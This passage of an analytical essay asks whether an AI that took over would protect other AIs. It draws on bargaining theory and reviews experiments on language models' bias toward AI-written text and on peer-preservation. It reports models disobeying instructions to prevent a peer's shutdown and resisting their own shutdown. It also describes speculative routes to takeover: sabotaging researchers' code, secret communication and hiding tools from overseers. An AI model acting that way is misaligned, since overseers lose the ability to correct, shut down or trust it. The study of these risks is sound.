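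A preference against destroying existing minds would help the AIs that existed at the time of the takeover, but not the minds the victor created afterwards, which could soon be nearly all minds. We also couldn't infer much about how the victor's workers would fare from how much it gave to other AIs, because the workers would live in the part of the economy it kept. If a type of worker that didn't suffer produced 5% less, a victor prepared to give up 1% for other AIs would probably not use it.

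Even a large gift could leave each AI with very little. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman explains why dividing income equally among humans and AIs would fail. AIs that spent their income on copying themselves would make up more and more of the population, until each individual's share was only enough to run the cheapest AI that qualified. Shulman was worried about the humans, but the same could happen to AIs living on a fixed gift from the victor.

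### What a weaker AI could get by fighting

An AI that can fight doesn't have to rely on generosity to get a share of resources. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when both sides could avoid the costs by agreeing on a division beforehand. Suppose AIs A and B dispute resources worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A therefore expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, and B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both. The exchange about *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* connects the hope that AIs would compromise with humans to the view, common among social scientists, that war is usually costly.

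But the compromise reflects how well each side would do in a war.

| B's chance of winning | What A expects from war | What B expects from war | A's share in splits that beat war for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.88 to 1 |

If B's chance of winning is only 0.02, fighting is worse for B than getting nothing, so A doesn't need to offer it anything. B can hold out for a share only if its chance of winning outweighs the damage it would suffer by fighting. The calculation is the same whatever A and B are made of and however they came to exist, so a powerless AI is no better protected than a powerless human.

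B could do better if it could commit itself to fighting. Suppose it convinced A that it would go to war unless it received 0.05, even though war would be worse for it than surrender. A would get 0.95 by agreeing and expect 0.88 by refusing, so it should agree. But A would have to believe the threat, and it could try to commit itself to refusing. An AI that the victor had designed probably wouldn't be able to commit itself to fighting.

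Fearon also explained why war can happen even when a better deal exists. One reason is that each side may exaggerate its strength, and another is that a side that expects to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use that strength later. Suppose the resources produce 1 unit a year for ten years, and B has a 0.2 chance of winning this year and no chance after that. Fighting now is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 = 1.9 to B. A can hand over at most 1 this year, and B can't rely on A's promises about later years, so B fights. Rapidly improving AIs could often be in this position, since a small lead might soon become a decisive one.

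### Why one AI may see another as a threat

Salib argues that an AI thinking of building a more capable system has the same reason to fear it that people would, if it can't be sure of that system's goals. He imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on, and destroys the maker when the maker tries to disable it.

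Salib thinks that giving the new AI the same goal usually wouldn't solve the problem. If the first AI wants to maximise the number of paperclips it makes itself, a second AI with that goal, even an exact copy, will want to maximise its own output, and the two will compete for metal. Salib expects self-referring goals like this to be the default, because training has to reward a system for what it does, and a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little. Copies would not compete in this way if their goal were for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, so the risk of conflict depends heavily on which kind of goal training produces.

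Using the same reward to train the second AI doesn't guarantee the same goal either, because a system can learn to value something that was only correlated with reward during training. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training environments always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more reward. When the researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Likewise, one paperclip AI might come to value bending metal and its more efficient successor might value casting it, even though both were trained on the same reward. Each would then want to stop the other from wasting metal.

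Salib therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would avoid improving themselves until they could control what their successors wanted. He adds that AIs also have reason to fear newer models because humans tend to stop running the old ones. If an AI would fear even an improved version of itself, it seems unlikely to trust a stronger AI from another company just because both are AIs.

This fear could still lead AIs to cooperate. Salib suggests that the first few AIs capable of improving themselves might join forces to stop humans from building better ones, by corrupting data or planting bugs in researchers' code. These AIs would be allies, but their aim would be to prevent other AIs from being built.

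The argument depends on its assumptions about goals. Salib acknowledges that an AI would accept a successor that served its priorities perfectly, and an AI with no strong goals would have little to lose. Current systems may be closer to the second case. According to the summary of a later article on AI Frontiers' *Peter N. Salib* page, classic arguments involve AIs with arbitrary, hard-to-comprehend goals, but language models aren't like that, though they carry other risks. If the AI that took over had developed from a language model, it might be less suspicious of other AIs than Salib's paperclip-maker, or it might have acquired more definite goals by then.

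### Why a misaligned AI might side with humans

If AIs fear one another, humans may be able to win some of them over. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, a proposal written to provoke disagreement, recommends promising AIs a large reward for cooperating with humans. Humans would pay it after they had solved alignment, when they could easily check which AIs had helped. A misaligned AI that can't take over by itself, but could slightly help other AIs to do so, would side with humans if

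U(pay) × p > [U(takeover) − U(pay)] × d

Here p is the chance that humans stay in control even if this AI works against them, and d is how much its defection would lower their chances. U(takeover) is how much the AI values a takeover by other AIs, and U(pay) is how much it values the reward. The AI gets zero value if it defects and humans stay in control anyway.

Suppose takeover is worth 1 to the AI, the reward is worth 0.5, p is 0.6 and d is 0.01. The left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.005, so the AI should help the humans. If its wants never saturate and the reward is worth only a billionth as much as takeover, it should help the other AIs. Such an AI is like the linear victor, and is as hard to bribe as it is to persuade to be generous.

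Solidarity would show up in this formula as a high U(takeover). An AI that didn't care whether humans or other AIs ruled would have a U(takeover) of zero, and any reward it could count on would be enough to win it over. The proposal suggests that developers vary the early goals of different generations of AI, so that a misaligned generation would have little to gain from the rule of the next.

Other AIs could make offers too. If they would pay the AI as much as the humans would, the right side of the formula grows by that payment times the chance that humans lose. In the example above, the right side becomes 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.205, and the AI still helps the humans. If p falls to 0.4, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.305, so the AI sides with the other AIs. According to the proposal, a bidding war would have limits, because humans would never offer an AI more than 1% of the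 future if it could raise their chances by only one percentage point.

The proposal models incentives but doesn't test the model on any AI. The model also depends on humans keeping their promise, and the proposal notes that once people had won, they might not want to use resources on paperclips for a misaligned AI. But if the model is even roughly right, an AI would choose a side based mostly on who was likely to win and who could be trusted to keep their promises, and it would have no special reason to choose other AIs.

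### Suffering without hostility

A victor could create Shulman's mining robots, which suffer because suffering makes them better at their job, out of indifference rather than cruelty. It would choose whichever design worked best and ignore how the robots felt. Humans likewise didn't set up factory farms out of hatred for chickens. The victor would also have more control than farmers, who have to work with the animals that evolution gave them, because it could design its workers' wants as well as their abilities.

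That makes consent a poor safeguard. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes an AI that willingly seeks out painful experiences because its controlling processes keep it committed, while other parts of its mind strongly object. Legal rights could be worthless for a similar reason. A company could give an AI the right to vote and own money, but program it to vote as the company wished and send back every dollar, leaving the rights "empty shells". Shulman was discussing AIs that humans create, but a victor could treat its workers the same way. They might never complain or resist, and in the bargaining model they would have no chance of winning and so no claim to a share.

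Indifference doesn't make suffering inevitable, though. The most efficient workers might feel nothing, or they might enjoy their work. Shulman gives the example of sheepdogs, which love herding. If designs that didn't suffer required almost no extra resources, even a victor that cared only slightly about its workers might choose them. Nobody knows how often suffering would be useful or how many resources it would take to avoid. Shulman thinks either humans or AIs could consider everyone affected when making these decisions.

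### Trade, contracts and trust

A weaker AI might still be treated reliably well by a victor that didn't care about it, for example through trade. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to do. A victor might therefore let less capable AIs keep working for themselves and buy what they produced.

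The principle depends on the stronger party being unable to take what the weaker one owns. Suppose a weaker AI does 6 units of work on its chips, keeps 3 and trades the rest, leaving the victor 3 better off. If the victor could get 10 by running one of its own copies on the same chips, it would gain 7 more by seizing them than by trading. Only the resources needed to seize them or the damage to its reputation would stop it. The weaker AI is safest if it can do something that the victor's copies can't, or if other powerful parties would object.

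Law could discourage AIs from seizing one another's resources. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (AXRP, 2025), Salib discusses giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who unreasonably interferes with them. He is considering AIs whose goals partly conflict with human goals, and he thinks how they treat people will depend on how people treat them. Similar rights among AIs could protect even quite weak ones, much as a poor person can sometimes win a court case against a rich company.

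Courts work because something stronger than either party enforces their rulings. After a takeover by a single AI, the only possible enforcer would be that AI. If a group of AIs with comparable power took over, they would need rules among themselves, and they might find it easier to apply those rules to everyone. But they would also decide whom the rules covered, and human societies have often had elaborate property law for some people while treating others as property.

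Scholars disagree about how easily AIs could trust one another. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their own goals, and to let others verify the change, could make keeping their promises a final goal. Salib suggests that AIs could show one another their code, that copies could predict each other (as in the arguments for cooperation between similar reasoners), and that there might at first be only a handful of AIs to coordinate. Two AIs might settle a conflict by building a joint successor with a mixture of their goals. This would deal with Fearon's problem of shifting power, since neither original AI would remain to break the agreement after growing stronger.

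Most of these methods require one AI to read another's goals. Salib says an AI can't read even its own, because training spreads them across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. He notes that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. An AI that could understand it could probably also check the goals of its successors, so it would have less reason to fear improving itself. It is therefore hard to argue both that AIs would fear their successors and that they would easily trust their rivals.

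A tool that lets one AI check whether another is sincere would also let developers check whether a model is loyal to them, so it would be unusual for AIs to be transparent to one another but opaque to humans. Before a takeover, an AI would also have to consider that a message from a supposed ally might have come from a human overseer. AIs could get around these problems by developing better tools than humans have and keeping them secret.

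*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* concludes that how easily misaligned AIs could cooperate with each other depends on how capable they are. An AI of about human level that hoped for a reward from some future AI would have to rely on a system it had never met and that had promised it nothing. Humans could make their promises publicly and start building a record of keeping them, for example by paying AIs that admitted to being misaligned. AIs well above human level that existed at the same time might understand one another's training, communicate in secret and alter their own code to make binding commitments. According to the proposal, they might well find it easier to cooperate with each other than with humans.

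Better trust among powerful AIs would make a takeover easier and a war between the winners less likely. It wouldn't necessarily help weaker AIs, because powerful AIs that could rely on one another would have less need to recruit weaker ones as allies.

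## Experiments on whether language models prefer AI-written text

An AI that had taken over might protect weaker AIs even if it had nothing to gain from them, if training had given it a preference for AIs. Experiments on current language models can give some evidence on whether training does this, which theory can't settle. People already use these models to choose between human work and AI work, for example when ranking job applications, marking essays or comparing products. A preference for AIs might show up in these choices long before any AI had power.

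So far, researchers have mostly studied models' preferences about writing. They test for AI–AI bias by having a model choose between items that differ only in whether a person or a model described them. They test for self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above text by people or other models, by having it compare its own writing with theirs.

### Two descriptions of the same item

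Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of AI–AI bias, published in PNAS as *AI–AI bias*. They adapted a classic kind of discrimination study, in which researchers send employers matching job applications under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. Laurito, Davis and colleagues varied the prose instead of the names.

The researchers used three kinds of item. For 109 products from an e-commerce site, GPT-4 reduced each human-written description to a list of features, and a model wrote a new description from the list. For 100 scientific papers, a model read everything except the abstract and wrote its own. The researchers limited the length of these abstracts because they were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For 250 films, a model wrote a plot summary from only the title and year.

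A model then saw the human and AI descriptions of the same item side by side and had to choose one. The prompts resembled requests people might make of an assistant, such as asking which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open models from the Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families, all now several generations old. As a human baseline, thirteen research assistants did the same task, six for each kind of item. Neither the models nor the research assistants were told who had written each description.

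| Items and the model that described them | Models chose the AI description | People chose the AI description | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Paper abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The gap between language models' and people's preference for AI-written text is very large for products, moderate for abstracts and small or absent for films. Laurito and colleagues count only this gap as bias, because a preference that people share might be a preference for better writing.

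*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the study, covered products and abstracts and gave slightly different figures. GPT-4 chose the product that GPT-4 had described in 88% of cases, compared with 28% for the human judges. For abstracts, the figures were 77% and 60%. The preprint's human percentages count "no preference" answers in the total. Without those answers, they rise to about 30% and 65%, and the gap for abstracts narrows from 17 points to about 12.

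The preprint also reports results for more judges. Qwen1.5-4B, the smallest model with usable results, chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 53% of the time, while larger models from the same family chose them more than 80% of the time. The bias therefore seems to require some ability to tell the texts apart. It doesn't seem to depend on sales talk. When the researchers stopped asking the writer to make the product attractive to buyers and withheld the product's title, GPT-4's preference only fell from 88% to 87%.

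### How the order of the options can hide a preference

Language models often favour whichever option comes first. In the published study, GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed every pair twice, once in each order, so that this bias couldn't favour either the human-written or the AI-written text.

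The habit can still make a real preference look small. They give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. The AI text comes first in half of all the comparisons, so the automatic choices contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percentage points. The other choices contribute 0.2 × 0.9 = 18. The model appears to choose AI text 58% of the time, although it chooses it 90% of the time when it pays attention to the texts. In general, if f is the share of automatic choices and b is the preference in the rest, the experiment measures

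0.5f + b(1 − f)

Laurito and colleagues didn't correct for models' tendency to choose the first option, so some models' true preference for AI-written text could be stronger than the published figures. This tendency probably doesn't explain Qwen1.5-4B's weak preference, though. That model chose the first product about 68% of the time, as expected if it took the first option automatically in 35% of cases and otherwise decided by the text. Correcting for that raises its preference for AI-written text only from 53% to about 55%.

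A model like the one in the example would also be a poor ally to other AIs, because who wrote the text would affect only one in five of its decisions, and the order of the options would determine the rest.

### Style, quality or familiarity

The judges were not told who wrote each text, so these results are about style. A model could prefer the way AI text reads without representing its author as an AI. Laurito and colleagues still call the bias discrimination, because the choices vary with the author's identity whether or not the judge recognizes it. In some cases, they find a halo effect the most plausible explanation, meaning that AI prose leads a model to judge whatever it describes more favorably.

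Another possibility is that the AI descriptions were better. The human judges are a check on this, assuming any useful sign of quality in the writing would influence people too. Quality could explain much of the preference for abstracts and films. People also liked most of these AI texts, and for every kind of item both people and models chose GPT-4's text more often than GPT-3.5's. Quality explains the product results much less well, since people preferred the human description by almost two to one and the models strongly preferred the AI one.

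The check is rough, however, because it relied on only six research assistants, who weren't spending their own money. Models might also notice something useful that people miss, and the preprint mentions that they may be "superhuman" shoppers. Human writing contains hints of the writer's class, nationality and native language, which AI prose mostly lacks, and some of the bias may be ordinary social prejudice against those hints. Laurito and colleagues expect this prejudice to explain part of the effect and leave open how much.

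The design also can't measure how strong the preference is. Both descriptions were of the same item, so the judge lost nothing by choosing either one. Someone who picks a blue mug over an otherwise identical red one nine times out of ten may not be willing to pay a penny more for it. Researchers could measure the preference's strength by pairing AI descriptions with steadily worse products until the judge switched to the human description.

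The third explanation is familiarity. Language models predict text, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to a given model. AI-written text tends to be more predictable to other AIs than human text is, and a model's own text should be the most predictable. In a 2024 study, Wataoka and colleagues attributed models' preference for their own text to this predictability. If familiarity were the only cause, models should like their own text best, other models' text somewhat less, and human text least.

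One result in the preprint doesn't fit this well. GPT-3.5 chose its own product descriptions over human ones 74% of the time but chose GPT-4's over human ones 89% of the time, so it apparently favored the stronger model's writing over its own.

### Whether models prefer their own writing

Early work on self-preference tested whether models recognize their own text and favour it for that reason. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model, and asked either which was better or which one the model had written. They define self-recognition as the ability to tell one's own text from other text, and say that this does not imply that the model has any notion of itself.

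GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human ones. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both recognized their own text more than 90% of the time. Across training runs, the models that recognized their own text better also favoured it more. The same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing text lengths or counting vowels. Panickssery and colleagues think recognition causes the preference, but they acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove it.

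The weaker models' answers often depended on the order of the summaries. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the two summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 reversed 58%, compared with 25% for GPT-4. Llama 2 could tell its own summaries from human ones, but not from those of the two GPT models. When GPT-4 saw a single summary and was asked whether it had written it, it nearly always said no, even when it had. The models' apparent self-recognition was partly an ability to tell AI text from human text, which is an easier task.

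Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) separated these two comparisons in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, and had several models write alternative versions with the same content. Each model then chose the stronger résumé from pairs in which one version was its own. In its simplest form, their measure of bias is the rate at which a model picks its own version minus the rate at which it picks the other, so a bias of 70% means the model chose its own version 85% of the time.

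The larger models preferred their own résumés to human-written ones, with biases of 68% to 88% even after the researchers controlled for quality. Only some of the models also preferred their own résumés to those by other models. DeepSeek-V3's bias towards its own résumés was 69% when the alternative was by Llama 3.3 and 28% when it was by GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference between their own résumés and other models'.

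Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from cut this bias by more than half, as did having it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own text.

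Later work suggests that researchers had overestimated self-preference. If a model writes well, impartial judges should rate its text highly, including the model itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite a study that attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones. Chae, Kim and colleagues tried to eliminate the influence of prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

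About half the time, a simple program could tell which of the ten models had made a selection, while guessing would succeed a tenth of the time. In the raw scores, seven of the ten rated their own selections above other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 gave its own an extra 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Two models rated their own selections significantly lower than others', Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that barely told the selections apart, each giving at least 81% of its ratings as one of two neighbouring scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

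That result counts against familiarity with one's own taste as a cause, but not against familiarity with wording, since every model chose from the same sentences. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, each write 30 short texts, such as an essay on Brexit and a report on sleep deprivation. Each model then gave each of the 90 texts a score out of 10. To estimate how a judge would have scored its own family's texts if it were impartial, he used its scores for the other families' texts and the other judges' scores for its own family's.

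When no author was named, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points above the estimate of what each text deserved, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 above, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 below. With only three models, that estimate depends heavily on the other two judges. Still, some models appear to prefer their own prose even after allowing for quality, and at least one has the opposite tendency.

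Models therefore seem to prefer AI writing in general more consistently than they prefer their own. This is more relevant to the solidarity assumption, because a preference for only their own text would at most suggest loyalty to copies of themselves. But it is still a preference for a way of writing, and the results change when the judges learn who wrote the text.

### When the judges know who the author is

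Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, including science fiction, Cockney and one that avoids the letter "e". Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people and 13 language models which version fitted the style better. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped ones.

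| Labels | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Models chose the same AI passages 34 percentage points more often when the passages were labelled as human-written, and people chose them 14 points more often. All 13 models shifted towards the human label, and each shifted more than people did on average. If models favoured authors for being AIs, the label should have had the opposite effect.

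The labels in this experiment named GPT-4 and Queneau, so the models might have been deferring to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated it with the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", then with "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found similar shifts both times. They also had 14 models choose between Queneau's texts and texts written by all 14 models. The models chose the AI text 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped labels.

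Models sometimes followed the labels over plain facts. GPT-4's attempt to write without the letter "e" contained nine of them. Models chose it 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People were less likely to choose it when they thought a human had written it. In the Cockney exercise, swapping the labels raised the rate at which models chose GPT-4's version from 23% to 90%. In the larger experiment, models switched to the other text in about a third of the 5,846 pairs of judgments in which only the labels changed.

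Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn from their training data to associate AI work with criticism, and that training on human feedback teaches them to treat human judgment as the standard. If so, their deference comes from training and might not persist in an AI that had escaped its trainers. Labels that contrast human and AI work also make the purpose of the test fairly obvious, so a model might give the answer it expects people to approve of. Even so, these results fit badly with the simplest version of the solidarity assumption, in which a model treats work more favorably once it learns that another AI made it.

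Models do not treat all AIs alike either. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts that the three had written, with true, false or no author labels. The "Claude" label raised scores and the "Gemini" label lowered them, whichever model had written the post. False labels shifted the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points. These results seem to reflect brand reputation more than a preference for AIs as a group, especially as Gemini also gave lower scores to texts labeled as its own.

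In the second part of their experiment, Chae and colleagues took selections of story ingredients that a judge had scored about equally when it didn't know who had made them. They labelled each one either "your own selection" or "another language model", without using brand names. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher out of 7. Who had actually made them had almost no effect.

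Compared with the scores they gave without labels, six of the ten models scored work higher when they believed it was their own and lower when they believed another model had done it. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the first effect. GPT-5.5 showed only the second, taking 0.34 points off the work of "another language model". No model significantly raised its scores for work it believed another AI had done. The experiment had no label for human work, so it can't show whether the models would have treated a person worse.

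This resembles the favouritism of Tajfel's schoolboys, except that the favoured group is the individual model. The same ten models showed the effect when judging research proposals as well as story ingredients. They gave proposals labelled "own" an extra 0.2 points out of 10 overall, though they scored them slightly lower on feasibility.

Popov's experiments tested a subtler cue, the name in a document's filename. The same document might be named "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey". For the 90 AI-written texts, all three judges gave slightly lower scores when the filename named an AI than when it named a person.

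| Judge | Extra score for its own family's texts, no author named | Change when the filename named an AI rather than a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | −0.13 |

A penalty of about 0.1 points out of 10 is much smaller than the shifts that Haverals and Martin found. It isn't clear whether this is because the models are newer, the cue is less conspicuous, or the models gave scores instead of making a forced choice.

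The results were less consistent for four documents that Popov had written himself. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave them 0.28 points more when the filename named a rival AI than when it named nobody, while Gemini 4 Argon gave them 0.18 points less. The effects also varied by document. Sonnet scored a sample exam answer 0.75 points higher with Claude's name on it than with a rival's, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower.

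The effect of Claude's name even depended on how the text reached the model. The average score Sonnet gave the exam answer rose from 3.56 to 4.25 when Claude's name replaced the neutral filename. But the two scores were almost identical when Popov sent the text through different software, and Claude's name lowered the score when he uploaded the text as a file. A stable loyalty would probably not depend on how the model received the text.

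### Liking a text and protecting its author

These experiments are not direct evidence of how AIs would treat each other. A parent can think their child plays the violin badly and still risk their life to save the child. Similarly, a model could rate text lower when it is labeled as AI-written and still care about other AIs, or prefer AI prose without caring about the AIs that wrote it.

The preference for AI prose doesn't reliably benefit AIs either. In the hiring simulations, it helps human applicants who used the right software, and the model that wrote the résumé gains nothing when the applicant gets the job. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely consequence, as long as AIs remain assistants, is that people would have to pay for AI writing help to get fair treatment from other people's AIs. AIs would benefit only in their more speculative scenario, in which AI agents trade on their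 own account and come to deal mostly with each other, and even then a person could pass as an AI by using one to write.

Protecting another AI would usually also mean giving something up, which no model had to do in these experiments. The judges spent an imaginary client's money or handed out unlimited points. In the hiring study, a single instruction could weaken the bias considerably. To test for protection, researchers have to give a model something to lose or an order to disobey, as they do in experiments on peer-preservation.

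A victorious AI would also have better ways than prose style to tell which minds were AIs, and many of the AIs under its control might never write anything. If it built the suffering mining robots that Shulman describes, a preference for well-written product descriptions would not help them.

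## Experiments on whether models protect or value other AIs

In experiments on peer-preservation, a model can prevent another AI's shutdown only by disobeying its instructions. Other researchers have asked models to choose between benefits to AIs and benefits to people, and inferred from their choices how much the models value each.

### Protecting a peer from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, published at the machine learning conference ICML, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from six companies, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model learned about its past dealings with a peer AI, then got a task that affected whether the peer would keep running. Nobody asked the models to protect the peer, but all eight sometimes did so against their instructions. They did it more often when the peer had been cooperative, at rates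 of up to 99%, but also did it for peers they recognized as uncooperative. Models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* quotes Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the study, who warned that the whole system of oversight breaks if an AI monitor protects its peer by not reporting its failures. The study gives some support to the idea that AIs could end up on the same side before a takeover.

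The experiments are weaker evidence about what AIs would do after a takeover. Humans had decided that the peer might have to be removed, and the model gave up nothing of its own by sparing it, apart from whatever it risked by disobeying. An AI that had taken over would make that decision itself, and might want the peer's chips. Models were also more protective of peers that had cooperated with them, but solidarity shouldn't depend on whether an AI has been helpful. They protected uncooperative peers too, which fits solidarity better, but we can only tell whether they did so because the peers were AIs by comparing them with something that isn't one.

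### Replacing the AI with a human employee

A 2026 replication made that comparison. The researchers first repeated the original experiments with five of the eight models and found the same general pattern, including the effect of cooperation, in most scenarios. Their results for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash were more than 20 points away. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, its results also differed from those it had published. The replicators suspected that Google had changed something behind the interface, but they couldn't check.

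The researchers then replaced the AI peer with a human employee and kept the history the same. The model under test evaluated a colleague's work, and a low score would get an AI colleague shut down or a human colleague dismissed. A summary in the model's memory described the relationship and included a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. None of the four models tested showed a significant difference between protecting the AI and protecting the human.

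The models could apparently tell whether they were evaluating a person or an AI. A separate model read their reports and identified the colleague as a person in at least 99.8% of the human cases and as an AI in at least 95.7% of the AI cases.

This result counts against loyalty specific to AIs. If the models had protected their peers because those peers were AIs, they should have protected humans with the same record less. Instead, they seem to protect colleagues in general. The original result could easily be mistaken for solidarity among AIs because every colleague in it was an AI.

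The comparison is imperfect, though. Losing a job is usually less serious than ceasing to exist, so a model that protects both equally might care more about the human. But if the model thinks shutting down an AI is trivial because people can restart it from its saved weights, equal protection would suggest that it cares more about the AI. A closer match to a human losing a job might be an AI that loses its assignment but keeps running. The experiment also never made a model choose between an AI and a human, and a model that protects both might still favour one if it had to choose.

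### How much the lack of a difference shows

When a difference between two rates isn't statistically significant, chance could plausibly have produced it, but the rates may still differ. With few runs, chance can produce quite large differences.

The replication's main text lists 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and trust level, but a settings table in its appendix lists 100. If models protected their colleagues about 30% of the time, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 18 percentage points with 50 runs per group and about 13 points with 100.

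Suppose that models really do protect AIs more often than humans. The table shows how often an experiment would miss this if each of the four models provided one comparison and the researchers used the usual 5% significance threshold.

| True rate for AIs and humans | Runs per group | Chance that one model shows a significant difference | Chance that none of the four does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 50 | 53% | 5% |
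| 50% and 30% | 100 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 40% and 30% | 50 | 18% | 45% |
| 40% and 30% | 100 | 32% | 22% |

A strong loyalty to AIs would probably have shown up in at least one model, but a weak one could easily have gone unnoticed, especially with 50 runs. Pooling the several scenarios and trust levels tested for each model would make the real experiment more sensitive than the table suggests. But repeating a prompt shows only how a model responds to that prompt, so fifty runs of one scenario about one colleague are weaker evidence about models' loyalties than single runs of fifty different scenarios.

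To test whether two rates are equal, researchers could decide in advance how large a difference would matter, perhaps five percentage points, and run enough trials to rule out a difference that large. If both true rates were near 30%, reducing the margin of error on the difference to five points would take about 650 runs per group.

### Model size, reasoning effort and training

The replication also tested five models from the Qwen3.5 family, ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Larger models generally protected peers less, though the decline wasn't steady, and the effect of cooperation appeared only intermittently. The smallest model read the memory describing its peer in only about 46% of runs. Adding a one-sentence reminder raised the figure to 99%.

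If the trend continued, an AI capable of taking over might have little of this tendency. But the replicators suggest several reasons for the decline. Safety training may generalize better in larger models, in which case the tendency really is weaker. Larger models may also be better at noticing that they are being tested, in which case they might just be hiding it. Some of the strongest models available at the time showed the behaviour in the original study, so size alone doesn't remove it.

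Letting models reason longer before acting had no consistent effect on how often they protected other AIs. In one type of scenario, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peer more often at higher reasoning effort, GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often, and Kimi K3 showed no clear pattern. This makes it harder to predict how an AI that had taken over would behave, since it could think for as long as it liked. If models shared a settled loyalty to other AIs, thinking longer should probably push them all in the same direction.

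The researchers also looked at OLMo-3-7B, a small open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. The rates of its different protective behaviours added up to 16.3% after the model learned to follow instructions from examples, 17.5% after further training on preferences, and 15.1% in the final version. The total hardly changed, though the mix of behaviours did, so later training seems neither to have created nor removed the tendency, at least in this model. The version from before any instruction training couldn't use tools, so the researchers couldn't test whether the tendency came from the original training text.

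### Why models might protect their peers

According to Axios, Potter said that the name "peer-preservation" was "describing the outcome, not claiming an intrinsic motive". The models could behave this way out of loyalty to each other, from several other motives, or with no motive at all.

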